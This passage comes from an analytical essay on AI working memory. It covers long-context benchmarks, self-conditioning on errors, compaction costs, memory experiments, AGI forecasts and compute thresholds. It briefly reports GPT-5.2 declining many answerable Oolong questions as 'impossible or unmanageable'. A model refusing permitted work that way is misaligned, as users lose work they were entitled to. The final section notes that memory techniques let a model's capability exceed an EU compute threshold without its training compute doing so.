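A model that listed only D would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for a score of 0.67.

Google DeepMind reports that, on GraphWalks graphs of 256,000 to a million tokens, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 96.2%, Gemini 4 Argon 84.2%, GPT-6 Astra 71.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 66.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 65.0%. So GPT-6 Astra can find the right poem almost perfectly and still fail to keep track of a good part of a graph. The gap of more than 20 points is only a rough comparison because the two scores measure different things. But the GraphWalks range also includes shorter contexts, which should have made it easier in that respect. Gemini 4 Carbon's score suggests that models can overcome this weakness too.

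Comparisons between companies on this test are unreliable. According to figures that a Hacker News user listed from Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 scored 79.4% at a million tokens and the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.1%. Both scores are higher than what Google reported for Fable 5.1, a later model, on contexts of at most a million tokens. Differences in the set-up or the safeguards probably explain much of this gap, and could explain some of Gemini's lead too.

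A short program could also trace the links exactly, as it could solve the Tower of Hanoi. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is harder to solve with such a program because it requires judgement about each piece of text. It has two parts. In the artificial part, a model might be given thousands of text messages, each with a date and a user number, and asked how many are spam or whether spam became more common after a certain date. The messages come from existing datasets that include the correct labels, but the researchers normally withhold these, so the model has to classify each message itself. The other part uses transcripts of Critical Role, a show in which the cast plays Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. Fans have recorded every dice roll and spell by hand, and the researchers check the model's answers against these records.

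If the answer is a number, a near miss earns part of the credit:

score = 0.75^|error|

An answer that is off by two scores 0.56, and one that is off by ten scores 0.06.

Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. They had more trouble picking out the relevant messages and adding them up than classifying them. Giving four models the correct labels raised their scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points.

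Some models often didn't attempt an answer. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% of the total. GPT-5.2, which did so well on MRCR, attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% of the total. When it didn't attempt a question, it usually described the task as impossible or unmanageable.

Gemini 3 Pro had a different problem at that length. On 45% of the questions, it ran out of reasoning tokens before it gave an answer. DeepSeek-R1 often labelled the messages one by one in its reasoning and ran out of room, and it scored below random guessing on the artificial part. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that models may need to use a less careful strategy on input this dense, such as checking their work less often. Deciding how much to write down is part of managing working memory, so some of these failures are failures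 to manage it. More computation alone didn't fix them. A higher reasoning setting helped GPT-5-nano on short inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

Searching the text worked less well than reading all of it, at least with a simple search tool. When GPT-5 could search the Dungeons & Dragons transcripts in up to five steps, it scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it had the same transcripts in its context. This supports Amodei's preference for keeping everything in context. Search is hard to use for a task like counting every spell, because the model can't know in advance which words the players will use to announce one.

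The newest frontier models in the study, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, came out in late 2025, and the GPT-5.4 scores in Sandlund's comparison are only slightly more recent. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon may well do much better, but MRCR scores are a poor way to predict how much better, given what happened with GPT-5.2.

### How a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes

Long jobs also fill the context with the model's own output, including its errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the researchers name a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. If "apple" is 12, "river" is 45 and "chair" is −30, the correct totals after each word are 12, 57 and 27.

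Small improvements can matter a great deal in such a task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, the number of steps it can complete with an overall chance of success s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps. On a test of single steps, the two models would score almost the same. Benchmarks of short questions can therefore make progress look slow while the length of the tasks models can finish is growing quickly.

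The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, which turned out to be false. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge, and the gain did not appear to shrink as size increased. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, because its accuracy on each turn fell as the conversation went on.

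Either the growing context or the models' earlier mistakes could have caused this decline. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every past answer was correct, the smaller models did worse than at the start, which is ordinary context rot. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to predict the likely continuation of a text, and after many wrong sums, another wrong sum is more likely.

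Size helped with only one of the two causes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the researchers added errors to it. This is some of the clearest evidence that adding parameters alone leaves a memory problem unsolved.

Reasoning before answering removed this effect. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern, or that the models may have worked on each turn afresh because the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns. For models without reasoning, removing earlier turns from the context also reduced the effect, while telling them to check their answers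 did not fully solve it. So deleting wrong text can help a model even when the text fits easily in its window.

Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without writing out their working, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add up a batch of more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176, with at least 80% accuracy. Qwen3-Next, which combines ordinary attention with the fixed-size memory of Gated DeltaNet, beat larger models that use attention alone. That gives some support to the case for built-in memory, though the models also differed in training.

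Since then, reasoning before answering has become standard. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's API rejects requests to run that model with reasoning switched off, so developers can't recreate the condition in which self-conditioning was worst. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 questions inherited conclusions more readily than its predecessors did, and that this helps it find the root causes of faults. If so, the shop agent would be less likely to keep repairing the retry code just because an early summary named it as the cause.

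But newer systems often keep a model's reasoning from one turn to the next. If the Qwen3 models avoided self-conditioning because their old reasoning was removed, keeping it could bring some of the problem back. Reasoning models can be misled by their own notes, as Kimi K3 was when it wrongly recorded that some trees in Pokémon were steps it could climb. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website, where one wrong step can change everything that follows.

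### The length and price of a reliable context

Models' use of long contexts has become more reliable much faster than their context windows have grown. GPT-5.4 already had a window of about a million tokens in March 2026. TrustList lists 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, and the same number for GPT-6 Astra. The shop agent's three million tokens still don't fit, however well the model uses the tokens that do. Better models may fill the window more slowly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

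Keeping less in context also saves money. A harness normally resends the whole context at every step, and providers charge a lower rate for the part they have already processed and cached. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that rate is $0.40 per million tokens, compared with $8 for new input and $40 for output. If a request contains more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input and cache prices and raises the output price by 50% for the whole request. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same base prices for new input and output, but Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens.

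For an agent that takes 500 steps with a context of constant size, the cost of rereading that context would be:

| Model | 100,000 tokens of context | 900,000 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $20 | $360 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $10 | $90 |

These sums exclude new input and output, any expiry of the stored text, and any surcharge from Anthropic for length. AI Insight Log reports that Anthropic dropped its premium for long prompts when it opened the million-token window to all users of Claude Opus 4.6. A surcharge is therefore partly a business decision, although attention takes more computation as the context grows.

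Compaction costs money because the provider has to process the new, shorter context from the beginning. Suppose the shop agent is using GPT-6.2 Astra and has 900,000 tokens in its context. Reading them once more costs $0.72, writing a 10,000-token summary costs $0.60, and storing the new 100,000-token context costs $1.00, for a total of $2.32. Each step after that costs $0.68 less, so compaction pays for itself by the fourth step. The saving isn't worth it if compaction loses the owner's rule about the live database.

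$360 is not much for a repair that would take a programmer a week, and prices are falling. Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that the price of stored input fell from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens between GPT-6 Astra and its successor, released less than three months later. For a single valuable job that fits in the window, keeping everything may already be cheaper than risking a bad summary. A company that runs thousands of agents a day would pay far more to do the same.

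## What happens when the same model gets different memory

A new model usually comes with new training, new prices and a new harness, so a better score on long tasks rarely shows how much of the improvement came from memory. Running the same model with two kinds of memory shows memory's effect more clearly. ARC Prize, NVIDIA and Anthropic each published such a comparison in 2026.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

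ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks for general intelligence. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. A model therefore needs to remember what it discovers. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with the median for people who completed that level.

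ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It doesn't preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests, so the model can keep information only by writing it in visible notes. Astra wrote these in its own shorthand. For example, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the time, its position, what it was carrying and its direction. The Provider Adapter harness instead uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the hidden reasoning and compact long histories.

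ARC Prize reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, at the "max" reasoning setting, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at "high". When both harnesses use the same setting, the smallest gap is about 36 points.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
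| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Each ARC Prize score comes from a single run, so chance may explain why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, but it can't explain six large gaps in the same direction.

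More reasoning helped mainly when the memory was poor. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning has to work the game out again at every move, and reasoning for longer makes up for some of the loss. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra did almost as well at the lowest reasoning setting as at the highest.

The gap of more than 60 points in the bottom row is puzzling, though. If the model produced no hidden reasoning, the harness had none to preserve, so the gap should come from other differences between the harnesses, such as compaction.

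OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished Pokémon FireRed but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than its score suggests, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its explanation.

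These results show that memory can greatly change what a fixed set of weights can do. They also seem to count against the idea that an intelligent system should choose what to remember, because Astra did much better when the harness preserved its reasoning automatically. If everything is kept, the model doesn't have to guess what it will need later, which was one of the arguments for long contexts.

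But the Provider Adapter doesn't remove selection altogether, since a compacted history still leaves things out. It also keeps memory in the form OpenAI trains its models to use, with their reasoning retained and summaries when a conversation gets too long. The Standard harness replaces this with notes, so the comparison is partly between a familiar kind of memory and an unfamiliar one.

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and it uses those conditions to compare companies fairly. The Decoder agrees with OpenAI that a benchmark always measures the set-up as well as the model, but points out that this one is meant to test the model itself. A person who forgot their thoughts after each move and had only a notepad would surely play worse too, so Astra's 62.7% is weak evidence of poor reasoning. But a system that could adapt to an unfamiliar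 notepad would be more general than one that couldn't.

### NVIDIA's comparison of who decides when to compact

In another set of tests, giving the model more control helped. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in NVIDIA's open-source harness. In the harness-driven version, the harness had the history summarised whenever it filled 80% of the context budget, but kept the first instructions and the ten latest events word for word. In the model-driven version, the model chose which events to replace with a summary and when. It could see how full its context was, received a warning near the limit, and could retrieve the original events from an archive. It was instructed not to consider compacting before its context was 85% full.

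The budgets ranged from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Most of the useful results come from OfficeQA Pro v2, a set of 90 questions about US federal receipts and spending. To answer them, an agent has to search and read a large collection of documents, which fills its context quickly.

With a budget of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% when the harness managed its context and 56% when it managed its own. That gain of about 31 correct answers is far too large to be due to chance. At the same budget, managing its own context raised Kimi K3's score from 41% to 43%, or about two questions, but cut the input tokens it processed by 41%. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved, but less than GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower when it managed its own context than under the harness's rule, until the budget was large enough that the choice made no difference.

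Most of this difference between models seems to come from how they used the tools.

| Model | Tasks in which it compacted its context | Typical reduction in context | Compactions whose originals it later reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42–53% | 3.7 times | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | 42–53% | 2.1 times | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42–53% | 1.8 times | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4% | 1.5 times | 14%, from very few cases |

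Opus 5.5 usually responded to the warning by finishing its answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol often read the tools' documentation and then compacted. Opus 5.5 is a capable model, so general ability didn't guarantee that a model would use a memory tool. Devoto and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Sol for something similar, because the company's coding agent has a related feature, but they don't know how any of the four models was trained.

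Opus could use the tools when given different instructions. When the researchers removed the advice to wait until 85% of the space was in use, it compacted regularly, and at a budget of 128,000 tokens its first compaction typically came at only 16%. The same change moved Kimi's first compaction at that budget from 84% to 29%, and DeepSeek's at 256,000 tokens from 83% to 40%.

Devoto and colleagues call this habit "context anxiety". At budgets of 128,000 tokens or more, it left Kimi and DeepSeek about eight points below the harness's fixed-threshold rule, while GPT and Opus showed no comparable change. Kimi's developers had penalised it in training for very long attempts, which may have taught it to save tokens unnecessarily. Adding one sentence of advice largely corrected the timing of both Kimi's and DeepSeek's decisions.

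The advantage of model-driven compaction shrank as the budget grew. On MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 machine-learning competitions, the advantage was much smaller and appeared only at the tightest budgets, probably because the tasks needed less context. This pattern fits the scaling view if context windows grow faster than the tasks people give to agents, but if the tasks grow just as fast, the results at tight budgets are a better guide to how useful model-driven compaction will be.

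The study has important limits. It used only 90 questions, so an eight-point loss is about seven answers. Shrinking the budget also only imitates a long task, since the answer to an OfficeQA question doesn't depend on a decision the agent made three days earlier. When a request went over the budget, the harness deleted the oldest events and tried again, which could lower a score by itself. Keeping ten events word for word may also have been a bad rule for a small window, because a few long documents could nearly fill it. Finally, the model-driven version added an archive and a usage gauge as well as letting the model make the decisions, so we can't tell how much of GPT's gain came from choosing well and how much from being able to look things up again.

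The result at 32,000 tokens looks unusual compared with those in *You don't need long context* (2026). That study repeatedly lowered the context limit for agents on three benchmarks of coding and command-line work and on FRAMES, whose questions need information from several documents. With only simple automatic compaction, each of two models scored more than two points below the baseline in at most five of 22 settings. Frontier closed models did about as well with short contexts as with long ones. Most of the tasks involved code that the agent could reread, so GPT's gain on OfficeQA may apply more to research that leaves little on disk than to long tasks in general.

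### Claude Fable 5 with a file for its notes

Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the game Slay the Spire, each with and without files for its notes. The launch announcement for Fable 5 uses "three times" for two results that are easy to confuse. Access to the files improved Fable 5's performance three times more than it improved Opus 4.8's, which is a comparison of how much memory helped each model. Fable 5 also reached the game's final act three times more often than Opus 4.8, which is a comparison of how well they played.

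For example, if the files had raised Opus's score by 5 points, they would have raised Fable's by about 15. These numbers are only an illustration, because the announcement doesn't give the scores, the number of games or the scale on which Anthropic measured improvement. The scale matters because a rise from 10 to 15 and a rise from 40 to 60 are both improvements of 50%, but the second is four times as large in points. The *System Card* lists no section on this test.

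With so little detail, the result is suggestive at best. But unlike the other two comparisons, this one tests whether a better model gets more out of the same memory.

### Whether memory replaces model strength

There are at least three ways in which good memory management could relate to the strength of a model. It could replace strength, so that weaker models gain most from it. It could add the same amount to every model. Or it could depend on strength, so that better models gain most. The difference between the gains of a large and a small model shows which is the case:

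D = (large model with managed memory − large model with basic memory) − (small model with managed memory − small model with basic memory)

| If good management... | Small model, basic → managed | Large model, basic → managed | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| replaces strength | 30% → 60% | 60% → 65% | −25 |
| adds to strength | 30% → 45% | 60% → 75% | 0 |
| depends on strength | 30% → 35% | 60% → 85% | +20 |

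The numbers in this table are invented, but the first and last patterns have real examples. In the Hangman experiments, forcing a model to update its private notes every turn helped the smaller Qwen3 model far more than the larger one. But MemGPT's tools helped GPT-4 about twice as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo. *LOCA-bench* (2026), which lets researchers control how fast an agent's context grows, also finds that memory tools and similar strategies generally help frontier models more than open ones.

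These examples suggest that the effect of memory depends on whether the harness or the model manages it. A harness can help a weak model by making decisions the model wouldn't have made itself. When the model has to decide what to write and when to look it up, a stronger model usually gets more from the same tools. Opus 5.5 shows that even a strong model also has to be in the habit of using them.

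ARC-AGI-3 doesn't fit this distinction well. Automatic preservation raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points and GPT-6 Astra's by 36 at the "max" setting, so the stronger model gained more even though the harness handled most of the memory management. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different sets of games. Still, better memory did not make up for using the weaker model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with good memory, well below Astra's 62.7% with poor memory.

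Notes can make up for a weaker model if they already contain the answers. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games. An agent running on Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 using manuals GPT-5.6 had written. This shows that a model can use what another has learned. But GPT-5.6's agent had already beaten these games, so its manuals may well have contained most of the solutions. The result doesn't show that Gemini 3.7 Flash could have managed its memory well enough to discover them itself.

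Even among frontier models, the effect of losing information varies a lot. Salle and colleagues tried five compaction methods with three such models and found that none beat the default, in which the model summarises its own history. Methods that discarded more lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points but didn't lower others' at all. In Microsoft's MEMENTO, compressing the reasoning reduced the larger model's performance less than the smaller one's. A strong model may be better at working without a missing detail, or at finding it again, which would make careful memory management less important as models improve.

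*CompactionRL* tested the same checkpoints with and without compaction, at two model sizes. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the models better at work that fits in one context window, but didn't consistently improve their work with compaction. One model scored 50.5 with compaction before that training and 48.2 after it. The drop is small, but it shows that a model can get better at work that fits in one window without getting better at working from summaries. Comparing an old model with a new one therefore can't separate the effect of a stronger model from the effect of practice with memory.

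A built-in memory mechanism can also help a model whose size stays the same. *REMORY* (2026) adds a small neural memory that preserves information from before a compaction alongside the written summary. Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash both improved consistently with it, repeating fewer tool outputs and making fewer tool errors on tests of web research and command-line work. The written summary alone evidently left out useful information, as text did in MEMENTO. The two models come from different families, so comparing them can't establish whether a much larger model would still benefit.

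### An experiment that would tell

Researchers could answer much of this question by testing every combination of model size and memory method on the same tasks. The models should come from one family, with the same training data and methods, and differ only in size. Three sizes would be enough to show whether a gap is closing. Each would do the tasks with five kinds of memory:

1. The harness deletes the oldest text when the window is full.
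2. The harness summarises the history at a fixed point.
3. The model has tools to summarise, store and retrieve, but no training with them.
4. The model has the same tools and has practised with them.
5. The model has a built-in memory as well as automatic summaries.

The tasks should come in several lengths, such as half, three times and ten times the context window. The short tasks measure ability when memory isn't a problem, and would also show whether memory training has damaged other abilities. Most of the long tasks should leave little useful information on disk, or the methods would look more alike than they are. The tasks also have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November, so those games can no longer show whether a better memory would help it.

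Every combination should have the same limit on total computation. Astra partly made up for poor memory by reasoning more, so without this limit a method could do better just by using more computation. The limit also penalizes methods that cause repeated work.

Besides task success, the experiment should separately count broken rules, repeated work and guesses later treated as facts. In real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. The shop agent could fix the double charge and pass every test, but still touch the live payments database without asking.

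Swapping summaries between models would also help. A small model could continue from a large model's summary, and a large model from a small model's. If the small model does much better with the large model's summary, its own problem is choosing what to write. If it does no better, it has trouble using the information. Chen and colleagues already varied the model that wrote the summary, so the remaining step is to vary the agent that continues from it.

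The main views predict different results on the long tasks. If scaling is enough, the five methods should perform more similarly as models get larger, and training with the tools should add little in the largest models. If models must be taught to manage memory, the fourth method should do much better than the third at every model size. If memory needs its own mechanism, the fifth should beat the fourth, and by more on longer tasks. The view that long-term learning is the missing ability makes no strong prediction unless the experiment adds a second task on which experience from the first would help.

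Comparing gains in percentage points can be misleading near the top of the scale. Suppose better memory raises a small model's success rate from 40% to 60% and a large model's from 80% to 90%. The small model gains twice as many points. But its odds of success rise from 2:3 to 3:2, while the large model's rise from 4:1 to 9:1. Both increase by a factor of 2.25, so measured by odds, memory helped the two models equally. The researchers should decide which measure to use before they run the experiment.

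They would also need many more tasks than most current studies have. If scores are near 50% and every combination gets its own sample of n tasks, the standard error of D is about 1/√n. With 90 tasks, that is more than 10 points, so a study could easily miss a real difference of 10 points. With 800 tasks, it falls to about 3.5 points, and a study would detect such a difference about four times out of five. Giving every combination the same tasks would reduce the number required, because some of the variation comes from the tasks.

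At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, rereading 100,000 tokens of context at each of 500 steps costs about $20, so 800 tasks would cost $16,000, not counting new input or output. Testing all 45 combinations of three model sizes, five methods and three task lengths would cost $720,000 at that rate, though the smaller models would be cheaper. A sensible first step would be to test only the smallest and largest models, each with untrained and trained memory tools, on tasks three times the length of the window. These four combinations would cost about $64,000 and show whether teaching memory management becomes less valuable as models grow.

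## What the answer changes in forecasts of general AI

How soon people expect general AI depends partly on which memory abilities they think it needs. If scaling is enough, the date depends mostly on how fast computing power grows. If general AI needs a memory mechanism that nobody has invented, forecasters also have to allow time for its discovery, which is much harder to predict. If models only have to learn to manage memory, large gains could come within months from new training and better harnesses. For example, OpenAI's memory features raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by at least 36 points without any change to its weights.

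A missing discovery delays general AI only if everything else is ready first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that models would otherwise be good enough at the start of 2029, and that researchers have a 25% chance of finding the missing mechanism in each year from 2027. They then have about a 44% chance (1 − 0.75²) of finding it in time, and a 76% chance of finding it by the end of 2031. Believing that the missing ability is long-term learning affects a forecast in the same way if such learning needs a breakthrough, but much less if good notes can provide it.

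### Three forecasts that include memory

In the February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei gave roughly even odds that his "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years, and 90% odds that it would arrive within ten. Patel had asked when an AI that had worked for him for six months would satisfy him as much as a human video editor would after the same time, so the estimate covers learning on the job. Amodei saw a good chance that companies would solve continual learning within a year or two, but he thought models could get most of the way to that level without it. His main technical doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. His forecast therefore doesn't depend on a new kind of memory, although general AI could arrive later than he expects if long contexts and broad knowledge aren't enough.

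Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that researchers would solve continual learning satisfactorily in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. That now looks unlikely. In late November, Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but still couldn't be his video editor.

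Khoja's forecast depends much more on a breakthrough. Khoja and Hiscott give his estimate as a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030, that a company will have released a model scoring above 95% on the definition he helped write. Long-term storage accounts for 10 percentage points of that score, so a model without it can't get above 90%. Khoja must therefore think long-term storage is at least that likely to be solved by each date. Those are high odds for what he and Hiscott call the most uncertain of the remaining gaps. Better notes can't bring his date forward, because the storage test doesn't allow files.

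In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined a company called OpenBrain whose AI overtakes people at every task during 2027. They considered that the most likely single year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In the story, OpenBrain is updating its model's weights every day by January. In March, thousands of copies of the model help the company develop a new kind of memory. The next model can feed its internal activations back into itself as well as write out its reasoning, and it stores long-term memories as vectors (lists of numbers) instead of text.

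Feeding a model's activations back into it could carry forward over 1,000 times as much information as feeding back a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds about 16.6 bits, roughly as much as one of the thousands of numbers in the activations. Kokotajlo and colleagues guessed that leading companies hadn't done this by 2025 because the model could no longer learn to predict many tokens in parallel, which makes training less efficient. The Neural Turing Machine had a similar disadvantage. The forecasters expected the trade-off to look much better by April 2027.

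*AI 2027* includes a new memory mechanism that arrives with little delay because AI does much of the research. The mechanism isn't strictly necessary to the forecast, because Kokotajlo and colleagues also thought the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in ordinary English.

### The AI Futures Project's update

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since moved its dates both earlier and later. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), progress depends on "effective compute", which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. A better way of managing memory would count as one of those improvements. The forecasters used their own judgement about whether current models lack something essential, such as continual learning. Kokotajlo was unimpressed by most arguments about the limits of current AI, but he found the limits on continual learning and the amount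 of data that models need especially plausible. The new model's median date for a superhuman programmer was 2032, several years later than the group's previous model had predicted.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

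Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 10 November with much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted for five months later. All of them now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

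Their summary doesn't mention memory. The methods it lists extrapolate from trends such as how well AI chooses research directions, how much it increases researchers' output, and how much of Anthropic's research it can do. These trends already reflect past improvements in memory, including longer context windows and trained compaction, because those improvements helped AI do the work. But the extrapolations could be too optimistic if memory becomes the main obstacle only in jobs longer than those the trends are based on.

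| Forecast | What would arrive | Estimate | Role of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI better than people at every task | 2027 the most likely year | A new mechanism, developed with AI's help |
| Khoja, October 2025 | A released model above 95% on the ten-ability definition | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 | Long-term storage needs a breakthrough |
| Amodei, February 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners | About 50% within one to three years | Long contexts and broad knowledge may be enough |
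| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Not mentioned in the summary |

These dates are not directly comparable. Only Khoja's is for AI that matches a well-educated adult, and his may be the latest partly because of the rule against files.

Faster research could also shorten the wait for a missing mechanism. At 1.7 times the old pace, a discovery that would have taken four years would take about two years and four months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) makes a stronger version of this argument. He still thinks that models lack basic learning abilities, but he expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks automated research will compress many years of progress into one. On this view, whether today's models can help invent the right kind of memory matters more than whether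 they already have it.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's report is evidence only about the automation of AI research. The report doesn't show that an AI that excels at AI research would quickly lead to AI that beats experts in every field, since that may depend on collecting data outside AI research. The objection seems especially relevant to long-term memory. Researchers can check within hours whether a model finds a fact in a long document, but they could need six months to check whether an agent gets better at a real job over that time.

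Other forecasters also disagree with the November dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. When summarizing their main disagreements, Patel doesn't mention memory either.

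### Measuring a technique in training compute

To include better memory in a forecast based on compute, someone has to convert one into the other. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a measure for this called compute-equivalent gain. It is the increase in training compute that would improve a model as much as a cheaper technique does:

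compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to reach the same score without the technique. Both assume that developers use compute as efficiently as possible.

A hypothetical model fixes 40% of long software faults without notes and 55% with them. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 percentage points to the score without notes, gaining those 15 points through training alone would take 10^(15/20), or about 5.6, times as much compute. The notes therefore have a compute-equivalent gain of about 5.6.

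Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often had only enough data to set a lower limit on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3's training used about 20 times as much compute, so the gain was more than 20-fold. The table gives some of the paper's other figures, which describe models from 2023 and earlier.

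| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving similar text from a store | More than 43 on one test of predicting text, less on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 times as much |
| Agents that delegate, use a memory and learn from mistakes | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times as much |
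| Chain-of-thought prompting | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times as much |

None of these figures isolates the effect of managing working memory, because retrieval was automatic and the agents combined memory with several other techniques. The figures also go out of date. For example, the chain-of-thought prompt helps less than it used to.

A high figure can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps. If a tenfold increase added only 5 points in the example above, the gain from the same notes would be 10³ (1,000), though the notes would be no more useful. If extra compute added nothing, C′ would not exist and the gain could not be calculated. This can happen with memory, because no amount of training can recover details missing from a short summary, while a tool that reopens the original text can.

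### Thresholds based on training compute

Some laws use training compute as a sign of how capable a model is. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. If small models gain a lot from better memory, a threshold like this won't account for some of what they can do.

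Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations and then gives it a memory technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on long tasks. On those tasks, the model would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, the figure *AI 2027* gives for GPT-4. But the total training compute would rise only to 4.04 × 10^24 operations, still well under the threshold, if teaching the model the technique took 1% of the original compute, and it would not rise at all if a new harness supplied the technique.

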